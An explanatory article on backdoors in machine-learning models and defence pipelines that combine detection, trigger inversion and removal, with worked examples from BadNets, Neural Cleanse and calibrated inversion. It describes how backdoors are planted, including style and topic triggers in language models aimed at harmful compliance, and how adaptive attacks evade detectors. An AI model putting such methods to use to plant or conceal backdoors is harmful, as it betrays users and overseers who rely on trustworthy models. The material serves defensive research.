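# Backdoor defence pipelines that combine detection, trigger inversion and removal

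## What are backdoors, and what do detection, trigger inversion and removal do?

A backdoor, often called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model works normally on other inputs, but the trigger makes it give an output that an attacker chose in advance, called the target, such as a class label or a piece of text. The first papers on backdoors in neural networks appeared in 2017 and dealt with image classifiers. Later work extended the idea to language models and to models that handle both images and text.

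Defences do one or more of three jobs. Detection checks whether a backdoor or a trigger is present. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input change that activates the backdoor. Removal changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that the trigger no longer works. A pipeline is a defence in which one of these steps uses the output of another.

### A stop sign with a sticker

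Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, supplied the classic example. They took 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit, warning), pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto some of the stop signs, changed the labels of those images to "speed limit" and trained a network on the lot. On ordinary images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. With the yellow square, 90.3% of stop signs came out as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards, for safety.)

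A buyer would normally vet a classifier by measuring its accuracy on held-out images. That check misses the backdoor because none of those images contains the square. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs did fall from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer would notice the drop only by comparing the classifier with an otherwise identical one trained without the backdoor.

Below, x is a clean input, y its correct label, f the model and t the target. The trigger function T turns a clean input into a triggered one, here by pasting on the sticker. A backdoored model gives f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t for most inputs.

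Suppose a training set holds 10,000 signs, and the attacker has put stickers on 200 stop signs and relabelled them. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data the attacker has altered, is ρ = 200/10,000 = 2%. The test set has 1,000 clean signs: 300 stop signs, 200 speed-limit signs and 500 of other kinds. The model classifies 950 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it handles correctly, is 95%.

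Next, someone who knows the trigger puts the sticker on all 1,000 test signs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's target, and it depends on which inputs one counts. Of the 300 stop signs, 294 come out as "speed limit", or 98%. Of the 500 other signs, 246 do. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, count every class except the target class, which gives (294 + 246)/800 = 67.5%. In symbols:

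- clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]
- ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = t, given y ≠ t]

Leaving out the target class matters because a flawless classifier with no backdoor would otherwise have an ASR of 20%, simply from correctly classifying all 200 stickered speed-limit signs as "speed limit".

A real experiment produced a gap like the one between 98% and 67.5%. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned a dataset of German traffic signs with 200 triggered images from a single class, 0.5% of the data. The trigger then made the model classify 99.6% of signs from that class as the target class, but only 54.6% of signs across all classes.

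### How attacks differ

An attack family is a group of backdoor attacks that share a type of trigger, a way of planting it or a type of target. The sticker belongs to the oldest family, the fixed patch. Its trigger function is T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m, where p is the pattern, m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Recovering m and p is enough to reconstruct the whole trigger.

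A blended trigger covers the entire image faintly: T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x, where k is another picture and α sets its strength. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used this method to attack face recognition, and 115 altered images among some 600,000 were enough for an ASR above 80%. In a variant, the paper blended in sunglasses at α = 0.2 for training and used them at full strength in the test. The trigger in the poisoned data can therefore look much weaker than the one the attacker later uses.

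*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp of the image as the trigger instead of an added pattern. The attack lays a coarse grid over the image, gives each grid point a small random displacement, interpolates smoothly between the points and moves the existing pixels accordingly. It uses the same displacements for every image. The attack success rate (ASR) on the German traffic signs was 98.78%, and human inspectors misjudged 28% of the images they saw, against less than 8% for each of four older kinds of trigger. The first networks responded to pixel-level artefacts of the warping, and Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for small patches, detected them. Nguyen and Tran then added training images with randomly altered warps and correct labels, which forced the network to respond only to the chosen warp. WaNet is therefore an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the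 defence it will face.

In all these attacks, one trigger works on every image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) instead trained a second network to generate a different pattern for each image, and penalised the classifier whenever a pattern made for one image worked on another. On the German signs, the attack succeeded 99.84% of the time when a sign carried its own pattern, and the classifier still labelled 96.80% of signs correctly when they carried a pattern made for another sign. A defender who recovers the trigger for one sign therefore learns little about the triggers for other signs.

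Tang and colleagues designed a backdoor to work only on images from one class, the source class. They put the trigger on some source-class images and mislabelled them, as usual, but also put it on "cover" images from other classes, which kept their correct labels. With 2.1% of the data altered, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of the rest. A defender who tests candidate triggers on images from a random mix of classes could easily dismiss the right one.

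These are mostly dirty-label attacks, which change the labels as well as the inputs, and a person looking through the training data might notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". A clean-label attack alters inputs but leaves their labels correct. In the running example, the attacker would put stickers on genuine speed-limit signs. But a network can already recognise those signs by their ordinary features, so it is less likely to learn the sticker. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that the simple version of this attack requires altering about 70% of the target class on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their own attack uses examples from the target class and some loosely related public images to compute a pattern that pushes images towards the inside of that class. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet set, it reached an ASR of 85.81% with 0.05% of the training data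 altered, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks. They also argue that such a trigger is as persistent as the natural features of the class, so attempts to remove it damage clean accuracy first.

An attacker with access to the finished model can insert a backdoor without touching the training data. The poisoning rate is then zero, so inspecting the training data cannot help. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited weights directly and kept ASR above 96% across four data sets and four network designs. Guo and colleagues left this family of attacks out of their overview, calling it inflexible and of limited interest. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, hold that direct editing gives the attacker more freedom than poisoning and helps evade many defences. By 2025, the family had grown to include attacks that flip a single bit of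 a stored model (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*).

Text allows other triggers. The simplest is a fixed phrase or rare word: *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) covers an attack that inserts "I watched this movie" and another that inserts strings such as "cf" and "mn". A writing style can do the same work. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), the attacker has a language model rewrite training texts in one of six styles, among them Bible, Shakespeare and Legal. The meaning survives and there is no odd word to filter out. (An honest user who happens to write legalese could set off such a backdoor by accident, which is unlikely with "cf".)

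A semantic trigger is a topic. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) introduced the best-known method. The attacker collects instructions about the chosen topic and has a model answer them with an extra instruction attached, such as an order to be negative. The attacker then deletes the extra instruction, so the training data contains only the original instructions and the slanted answers. *Lethe* (2025) gives "Joe Biden" as an example of a topic and classifies style and topic attacks as "triggerless". That label is misleading because the input's style or topic activates the backdoor.

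Attackers' targets have changed along with triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists compliance with harmful requests, steered sentiment and exploitable program code as targets. Computing the attack success rate (ASR) for such targets first requires a rule for which answers count as the attacker's, which was unnecessary for road-sign classifiers.

| Attack family | What activates the backdoor | How the attacker plants it | Example |
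|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | The same small pattern on any image | Patched images with the target label | BadNets |
| Blended image | A faint picture over the whole image | Blended images with the target label | Blended Injection |
| Warping | A fixed, smooth distortion | Warped images with the target label, plus randomly warped ones with correct labels | WaNet |
| Per-input trigger | A pattern computed for that one image | Joint training of classifier and pattern generator | Input-Aware Dynamic |
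| Clean-label | A pattern optimised towards the target class | Altered images of the target class, labels untouched | Narcissus |
| Source-specific | A pattern on images of chosen classes only | Mislabelled images plus correctly labelled cover images | TaCT (Tang and colleagues' attack) |
| Direct weight editing | Whatever the attacker builds in | Changes to the finished weights, no poisoned data | Handcrafted backdoors |
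| Phrase or rare word | A fixed string in the text | Texts with the string inserted | InsertSent |
| Style | A manner of writing | Texts rewritten in that manner | StyleBkd |
| Semantic | A topic | Slanted answers to questions on the topic | Virtual Prompt Injection |

The rows overlap. *Strategic Sample Selection*, for instance, includes clean-label versions of the phrase and style attacks.

### What each task takes in and gives out

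"Detection" covers two tasks. Model detection decides whether a classifier contains a backdoor, and sample detection decides whether a single training example or input, such as a picture of a stop sign, carries a trigger. Someone who has bought a finished road-sign classifier needs model detection. The company that assembled the 10,000 training images needs sample detection to find the 200 bad ones, and so does the operator of a car whose camera has just photographed a sign. Knowing that the classifier contains a backdoor does not tell the operator which signs to distrust, and throwing out one stickered photograph does not change the classifier. For both tasks, Guo and colleagues ask for two figures, the share of bad cases caught and the share of good cases passed, and both should be close to 100%.

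Trigger inversion estimates the trigger function from a model, usually with some clean inputs. For the road-sign classifier, it looks for a change to the image that makes the classifier label stop signs as "speed limit", without having seen the attacker's sticker. The result need not look like the sticker, so long as it activates the same backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues also count a weaker result as trigger inversion, an estimate of where the trigger is in the image.

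Removal, also called repair, purification or mitigation, changes a backdoored model to get rid of the backdoor. Guo and colleagues require that clean accuracy stay about the same and that ASR fall close to zero. With the counts above, a good result might be 945 clean signs correct instead of 950, and 8 stickered signs out of 800 misread instead of 540. One method is unlearning, which trains the model further on triggered inputs paired with correct outputs, such as stop signs that carry the sticker and the label "stop". Unlearning needs the trigger or a good enough copy of it. Other methods cut out suspect neurons or retrain on clean data. These need no trigger, so a cautious defender can apply them to every incoming model without a detection step.

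### What the defender has to work with

A white-box defender can read the model's weights and the activity of individual neurons, while a black-box defender can only send inputs and look at outputs. Removal as defined here requires changing the weights, so a black-box defender cannot do it.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe it as standard in the field to assume that the defender has a small, trusted set of clean examples. Tang and colleagues varied theirs from 1% to 10% of the size of the training set, which for the road signs would mean 100 to 1,000 images. A defender who also has the training data can look for the poisoned examples in it, but a company that sells a finished model may never release that data. Some defences also need a reference model that is known to be clean, to show what normal behaviour looks like. Someone who downloaded a model because they could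 not train one would find it hard to get such a reference.

These resources largely determine when a defence can act. Before training, the defender can filter the data. During training, the defender can use a procedure that makes the model less likely to learn the trigger. After training, the defender can only inspect the model, repair it, or screen its inputs while it runs. In the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, nearly 60% of the methods work after training and 33% during it. They regret the focus on defences after training because the attack has already succeeded by then and earlier intervention would be more effective.

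By the time someone receives another person's model, though, the earlier stages are over, and ordinary retraining may not help. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, as a downstream user might. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% when the signs carried the old trigger. Most pipelines are built for this recipient, who has a finished model and a modest set of clean inputs but doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

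## Why combine the three steps?

Detection, trigger inversion and removal are each useful on their own, but a defender who does only one of them still lacks what the others provide. The road-sign classifier is the easiest example to follow.

### The argument for combining

If a detector only gives a classifier a high score for "backdoored", the owner can either discard the classifier or keep using it and risk someone triggering the backdoor. Discarding it is fine for a small network that someone can retrain in an afternoon, but much less attractive for a model that took months and a large budget to train. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, ran into this problem. The programme began work in 2020 on telling backdoored models from clean ones. Its second phase, from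 2022, added removal, and the organisers came to see discarding a valuable model as often impractical.

A detector's verdict alone is also hard to check. If the defender has reconstructed a trigger, anyone can paste it onto a few hundred clean images of stop signs and count how many the classifier labels "speed limit". A high count is good evidence of a weakness, but not that somebody planted it. Ordinary training can make a model rely on shortcuts, such as the grass behind most pictures of cows, and Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit these "natural trojans" too.

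*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), which recovers trigger phrases from language models, proposes two further uses for them. One is unlearning, which trains the model to give safe answers to forbidden requests that have the most likely phrases attached. The other is to filter incoming prompts, using a second language model to check each one for the recovered phrases or others close to them in meaning. This filter needs almost no retraining, but the backdoor stays in the weights and a trigger missing from the list may get through.

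Removal without detection alters clean models too. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, stopped any removal method once it had lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points, and a defender who repairs every incoming model may lose that much accuracy on the clean ones for no benefit. The loss can be far larger. In a TrojAI removal round on language models, two of the seven entries that Reese and colleagues list left clean models at about the level of random guessing on a general-knowledge test.

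The defender also can't easily tell whether removal worked. Clean accuracy was already normal before removal, and measuring ASR requires a trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum partly solve this by having the defender plant a known patch backdoor, try many settings of the removal method and keep the ones that suppress the patch best. On CIFAR-10, the chosen settings also worked against all six published attacks they tested, including blended and warped triggers, and left an ASR of 4% or less. The settings failed against two attacks that Lukas and Kerschbaum designed against their own defence. Success on a planted patch is therefore weak evidence that the same settings will remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

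Lukas and Kerschbaum also argue, from the attacker's position, that poisoning more images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Five patched images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 gave an ASR of 69% and an AUC of only 0.56. Twenty images raised the ASR to 99% and the AUC to 0.80. Repairing a model poisoned with 10 images lowered its accuracy by about one point, and repairing one poisoned with 2,000 lowered it by nearly two. An attacker who has to survive both a detector and a removal method therefore has less choice in how many images to poison. This is a reason to use both methods, but it doesn't show that the output of one should be an input to the other.

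### The argument against

The same experiments also provide strong evidence against chaining the steps. Lukas and Kerschbaum tried unlearning with triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patches. With trusted images equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the blended trigger still worked 72% of the time after unlearning, and an optimised clean-label trigger worked 95% of the time, barely less than before. Their own removal method, which uses no trigger, cut these rates to 0% and 1%. The reconstructed patterns were often too different from the real triggers for unlearning to carry over to them, which fits the wider finding that better inversion goes with better removal. On larger models, both Neural Cleanse and Lukas and Kerschbaum's own detection method often found a backdoor without recovering the trigger well enough to repair the model.

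A pipeline also inherits every assumption of its parts. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that trigger reconstruction generally assumes a fixed pattern, so it would have difficulty with semantic triggers. Reese and colleagues add that it can also have difficulty when several triggers share a target. Many detectors look for one class that stands out, and *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) points out that an attacker might defeat one such method by planting a backdoor in every class. If each step depends on the one before, the pipeline works only on attacks that meet all these conditions. The steps may also share the same small set of clean examples, and if some of those are bad, the errors in the steps won't be independent.

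Trigger inversion can also take a lot of computing time. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) recover trigger phrases of up to three tokens (words or pieces of words) from fairly small language models. Based on their figures, finding a three-token trigger and tuning the detector would take roughly 30 to 87 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, depending on the model. Lukas and Kerschbaum's removal method, which doesn't need the trigger, took an hour or less on a standard image classifier.

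Some defenders have simpler options. Anyone with a trusted copy of the model can reinstall it. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known clean one, the defender can compare the two sets of weights, and Reese and colleagues say that having such a source model made detection significantly easier. Other defenders only need to know whether the model has a backdoor. The *Mystery Shopping* paper treats detection as the only viable defence in its consumer-protection setting. An inspector who repairs one copy of a product does not help the people who bought the others.

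Removal needs no detection verdict if it is applied to every model. In TrojAI's removal rounds, the organisers supplied a mixture of clean and backdoored models without saying which was which, and scored the models that came back. Their main score multiplies the fraction of the ASR that the method eliminated by the fraction of ordinary performance that survived, so a perfect score is 1. The best listed entry for language models reached 0.52. Reese and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that removal can avoid the difficulty of perfect detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is cautiously positive about trigger-free methods too. It describes a form of adversarial training, applied to a language model's internal activity, that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. It also describes simple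 classifiers that used the same kind of activity to detect when a backdoor was about to act, with an AUC above 0.99. Those classifiers worked on deliberately constructed test models, but they might fail on a backdoor trained to evade them.

Whether to combine the three steps depends mostly on the defender's situation. A pipeline adds work for little gain if the defender has a trusted copy of the model or only needs to know whether the model is backdoored. Repairing every model without testing it first makes sense when repair takes little compute and losing a point or two of accuracy doesn't matter. The case for combining is strongest when the model is expensive to replace, no trusted copy exists and somebody must justify or check the repair, provided that the inversion method can find the type of trigger used. If that is in doubt, the defender can run a removal method that doesn't need the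 trigger and use the reconstructed trigger only as an extra test and a filter, so that a bad reconstruction wastes time but doesn't spoil the removal.

### The order of the steps

People usually list the steps as detection, inversion and removal, and that order suits a defender with hundreds of models to check. Some TrojAI detectors are fast because they compute statistics of the weights without running the model. The defender can then run the slow trigger search only on the models these detectors flag. The risk is that the defender will never search for a trigger in a backdoored model that passes the first screen. Reese and colleagues found that weight statistics become much less effective on large, complex models.

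A defender can also invert the trigger first and use the result to detect the backdoor. Li and colleagues do this for a backdoor that makes a language model write long summaries when the user has asked for short ones. Their search builds phrases token by token and keeps those that lengthen the summaries most. It penalises phrases that affect the model's internal state in much the same way as an open request for length, because a word like "Detailed" also lengthens a clean model's answers. If the best phrase adds more tokens than a set threshold, they classify the model as backdoored. They then make it unlearn the backdoor by training it on prompts that contain the phrase, paired with answers of the proper length.

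The method flagged at least 8 of every 10 backdoored models, but also 13 of 80 clean ones. Without the marking-down, it flagged 66 of the 80 clean models, so with the steps in this order, the accuracy of detection depends on the search. When Li and colleagues tested the repaired models with the attacker's real triggers, summaries were 100% to 114% of their normal length, compared with 164% to 727% before repair.

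The least obvious order puts removal first. Calibrated trigger inversion, Lukas and Kerschbaum's version, searches for a pattern that works on the suspect model but fails on a repaired copy. This addresses a weakness of Neural Cleanse. Even a clean network has patterns that push most images into a given class, and a search for any pattern that works will often stop at one of these. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse produced a "trigger" that nobody had planted; it looked like an aeroplane, so the network classified it as "airplane".

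It starts by making the copy and fine-tuning it on trusted images. Training rewards the copy for correct labels and for keeping its weights close to the original's. To make the copy represent the classes differently, training also penalises it when the direction from one class's average internal representation to another's stays the same as in the original. Lukas and Kerschbaum expect this to move the representations of clean images but not those of triggered images, and so break the link between the trigger and the target class.

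Call the suspect model f and the repaired copy g. For each possible target class c, the defender starts from a random pattern δ the size of an image and adjusts it step by step on trusted images x with correct labels y, so as to reduce

loss(δ) = CE(f(x + δ), c) + CE(g(x + δ), y).

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the stated label. The first term is low when the suspect model outputs c, and the second is low when the repaired copy still outputs the correct label. Because the two models are nearly the same, an accidental pattern that makes the suspect model output c tends to mislead the repaired copy too, which raises the second term, whereas a planted trigger should keep both terms low.

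The defender then scores each class by how much better the pattern works on f than on g:

score(c) = Pr[f(x + δ) = c] − Pr[g(x + δ) = c].

The highest score over all classes is the score for the model. If a pattern turns 95% of signs into "speed limit" on the suspect classifier and 4% on the repaired copy, the score is 0.91. A pattern that fools both 90% of the time scores zero. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts g's accuracy on the correct labels instead. That would put a perfect backdoor near zero, so it is probably a slip; the formula here follows the paper's idea of a difference in success rates.)

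In the tests with patch triggers, the calibrated search beat Neural Cleanse at every poisoning rate. Its AUC against the six attacks ranged from 0.65 to 0.76 on CIFAR-10, which is too low to rely on. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset with 1,000 classes, it was 0.95 or higher for four of the six, including one that uses reflections as triggers. A single fixed pattern cannot reproduce a reflection, but poisoning made images easier to push into the target class, which was enough for detection. The search mostly missed warping (0.63) and the optimised clean-label trigger (0.55). The warping attack had an ASR of only 20% on ImageNet, so there was less of a backdoor to find.

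The repair must weaken the backdoor but need not remove it completely. If the backdoor stayed fully intact, f and g would respond to the trigger in the same way and the score would be near zero. For CLIP, OpenAI's model linking images and text, 1% of trusted data was not enough to remove most of the backdoors within the two-point limit, yet the detector still reliably identified the backdoored models. A defender can therefore use a repaired copy as a reference even if it isn't good enough to deploy, and keep the original, with its full accuracy, if the detector finds no backdoor.

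### A buyer with only the finished model

TrojAI focused on buyers who see little or none of the training data. Li and colleagues work in the same setting and point out that the clean examples contain no clue about the trigger, so the only evidence of a backdoor is in the weights. A buyer who has the weights can still attempt all three steps in any of the orders above, and a buyer with only black-box access could at least use a recovered trigger to filter inputs.

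It may be worth first checking where the model came from. Reese and colleagues consider, among other threats, an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. A buyer who can identify the original and trusts it has little need for a pipeline.

Otherwise, the buyer has to consider that the seller may be the attacker. Lukas and Kerschbaum mainly studied an easier case, in which an honest developer trains on data that someone else has poisoned. They also tested an attacker who controls training and confines the backdoor to a small random subset of the weights. The ASR was then still at least 75% after their repair, and their detector's AUC was no higher than 0.66.

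## How does Neural Cleanse carry out all three steps?

Neural Cleanse, the model for many later pipelines, begins with trigger inversion. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reconstruct a candidate trigger for every class that a classifier can output. If one candidate is much smaller than the others, they conclude that the classifier has a backdoor targeting that candidate's class. They then use the candidate to filter inputs or repair the classifier. The two earlier defences they knew of had no detection step and assumed that the model was backdoored.

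The method is meant for the buyer described earlier, who has the finished model and some clean images.

### Searching for the smallest patch

Making a clean road-sign network label every kind of sign "speed limit" would probably require covering a large part of each image. In the backdoored network, the sticker alone is enough on any sign. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut to the target class.

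Let δ(c) be the size of the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to class c. If a trigger of size |T| sends every image to the target t, then

δ(t) ≤ |T|,

because the trigger is itself such a change. If the attacker has also kept the trigger small to avoid notice, δ(t) should be far below δ(c) for any other class. The inequality follows from the definitions, but the comparison with other classes is a bet. It pays off only if the trigger is small and works on images from every class, and if no clean class is about as easy to reach. Most of the method's failures come from losing some part of that bet.

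The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the search estimates δ(c) for each class in turn. Each candidate trigger follows the fixed-patch formula, with Δ as the pattern, except that the mask m can take any value between 0 and 1. A candidate can therefore partly replace a pixel, and the search can adjust the mask in small steps. The mask has one value per pixel, shared by all colour channels, and Δ holds the colours.

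For class c, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise, over the clean images x,

CE(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), c) + λ·‖m‖₁.

The first term is the same cross-entropy penalty as in calibrated trigger inversion. The second contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values. A solid 4×4 sticker has a norm of 16. A bigger patch usually fools the model more easily, so reducing one term tends to increase the other, and λ sets the balance between them. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the candidate patch still works on more than 99% of the images. The result is roughly the smallest patch that makes the model assign nearly every image to class c.

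### Deciding whether one mask is too small

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the ten searches produce masks with norms of 62, 58, 65, 60, 70, 55, 64, 61, 59 and 12. The 12 looks suspicious, but the defender needs a rule for deciding whether a norm is low enough to flag.

The median of the ten norms is 60.5. Their distances from it are 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 0.5, 9.5, 5.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 48.5, and the median of those distances is 3.0. Statisticians call this the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 4.45, which would estimate the standard deviation if the norms followed a normal distribution. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

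index(c) = |norm(c) − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The class with norm 12 scores 48.5/4.45 = 10.9. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 2, so they would flag it as the target of a backdoor. The class with norm 70 scores 9.5/4.45 = 2.1, which is also above the threshold, but they flag only classes with small masks, because a large mask just means that the class is hard to reach.

With a mean and standard deviation instead of medians, the class with norm 12 would score only 2.9, because its unusual norm would inflate the standard deviation.

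According to Wang and colleagues, a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. It is safer to treat this threshold as a rule of thumb. If the norms followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall that far below the median by chance. That would be about 29 of the 1,283 classes in the clean face-recognition model, but none of them fell that low.

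### The original tests

Wang and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in four classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST, 10 classes), one for German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 classes) and two for faces (PubFig, 65 people, and YouTube Face, 1,283 people). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The poisoning rate was 10% to 20%, which is very high compared with later attacks.

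Neural Cleanse also uses two face-recognition models with 2,622 classes from the creators of another attack, Trojan Attack. That attack computes a trigger that strongly excites particular neurons inside the network and builds the backdoor around those neurons. The triggers were a square and a watermark, each covering 7% of the image.

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. The results were similar when the search used half of the test images instead of the training images. They provide little evidence about false alarms, though, because there were only five clean models, with the two Trojan Attack models sharing one clean original. The method flagged the correct target class in every backdoored model, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in the YouTube Face model and one in the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger.

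The recovered triggers worked at least as well as the originals, with an ASR above 97.5% in every model. In the four BadNets models they also appeared in the right corner, though they were smaller and, in colour images, not purely white. The recovered traffic-sign trigger had a mask norm of 14.7, compared with 16 for the original, and the recovered PubFig trigger had a norm of 171, compared with 576. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network may not learn the exact patch, and that the penalty on size then removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

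In the Trojan Attack models, the recovered triggers were in a different place from the originals and looked nothing like them. One had a norm of 311, while the attacker's had a norm of 3,481. The search had found an easier way to activate the backdoor, which was enough for detection but caused problems in the removal step.

### Three uses for the recovered trigger

The quickest use of the recovered trigger is an input filter, which leaves the model unchanged. The defender runs clean images and images with the recovered trigger through the network, and picks out the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activity differs most. The filter rejects any new input that pushes the average activity of those neurons above a set threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in each BadNets model, 4.3% in one Trojan Attack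 model and 28.5% in the other. Rejecting one clean image in 20 is a lot for a system that has to read every road sign, so the filter makes most sense as a temporary measure while the defender repairs the model.

Pruning uses the same ranking of neurons. The defender sets the output of the most suspicious neurons to zero, one after another, and stops when the recovered trigger no longer works. On the traffic signs, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the ASR to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor by themselves, but networks are so redundant that lower-ranked neurons could still activate it after those were pruned.

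The results of pruning also depend on which layer is pruned. The second-to-last layer of the YouTube Face model has only 160 neurons, which the model uses for both clean and triggered images, and pruning it cut clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer, an earlier layer that detects visual patterns, brought the ASR below 1% in all four BadNets models and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

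In the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender who had only the recovered trigger could wrongly conclude that the repair had mostly succeeded. The two triggers relied on largely different neurons. Of the neurons in the top 1% for either trigger, only about a tenth were in the top 1% for both, compared with 58% to 89% in the BadNets models.

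Unlearning gave the best results. Wang and colleagues took a clean sample equal to 10% of the original training data (all of it for PubFig, which is small). They put the recovered trigger on a fifth of the images, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on this sample for one pass. As a control, they did the same with clean images alone. The table gives clean accuracy and the ASR of the attacker's original trigger.

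| Model | Clean accuracy before → after | ASR before → after | ASR after training on clean images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.54% → 97.69% | 99.90% → 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 96.51% → 92.91% | 97.40% → 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.50% → 97.90% | 97.20% → 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 95.69% → 97.38% | 97.03% → 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 70.80% → 79.20% | 99.90% → 3.70% | 10.91% |
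| Trojan Attack, watermark | 71.40% → 78.80% | 97.60% → 0.00% | 0.00% |

The last column is the paper's best evidence for joining inversion to removal. Training on clean images alone barely weakened the BadNets backdoors, so nearly all of the improvement came from the recovered trigger. The trigger added nothing in the watermark model, because training on clean images was enough to disable the backdoor. Wang and colleagues think Trojan Attack depends on a few finely tuned neurons, which even clean training disturbs.

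The Neural Cleanse paper also tested unlearning with the attacker's real trigger, to see how much the imperfect reconstruction had weakened the defence. The largest gap was in YouTube Face, where unlearning reduced the ASR to 0% with the real trigger and 6.7% with the reconstructed one. That is a good result for a reconstruction, but it required clean images equal to 10% of the training data, which a buyer may well not have. Unlearning with Neural Cleanse's triggers did much worse in later experiments by Lukas and Kerschbaum, where the defender had 1% and the attacks were more varied.

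### What the search costs

The search runs once per class, so its running time grows with the number of classes. For YouTube Face, each class took 14.6 seconds on average, and all 1,283 took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor of the time. For the larger Trojan Attack models, a full search could take up to 17 days. Unlearning took little time by comparison.

Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of classes by mask size settles after about ten steps of the search, long before the masks themselves do. They therefore stopped the search early for most classes and finished it only for the 100 with the smallest masks, plus 100 random classes to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours with almost the same anomaly index (3.92 instead of 3.91).

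Guo and colleagues describe a later method that trains a second network to generate the candidate triggers. It ran 9.7 times faster than Neural Cleanse on a face model with 2,622 classes, but it also needs more computation as the number of classes grows.

### Where it fails

Wang and colleagues tested how large a trigger their method could detect. On the traffic signs, they enlarged the white square in steps from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels, and detection failed once it grew beyond 14×14, or 19% of the image. At that size, the mask for the target class was as large as those for clean classes. The limit was 18% for the handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a model with more classes needs a larger patch to push every image into a clean class, so a large trigger can still be detected.

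A trigger can also be large by this measure and hard to see. A picture blended over a whole 32×32 image at α = 0.2 fits the formula, with a mask of 0.2 everywhere, but its norm is 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, more than the 196 of a 14×14 square. Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that Neural Cleanse might reconstruct a reflection trigger correctly and still not flag it because its norm is too high. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports indices of only 1.65 and 0.81 for barely visible triggers on CIFAR-10. A warp doesn't fit the formula, since it moves pixels instead of painting over them. Later inversion methods drop the small-patch assumption to deal with such triggers.

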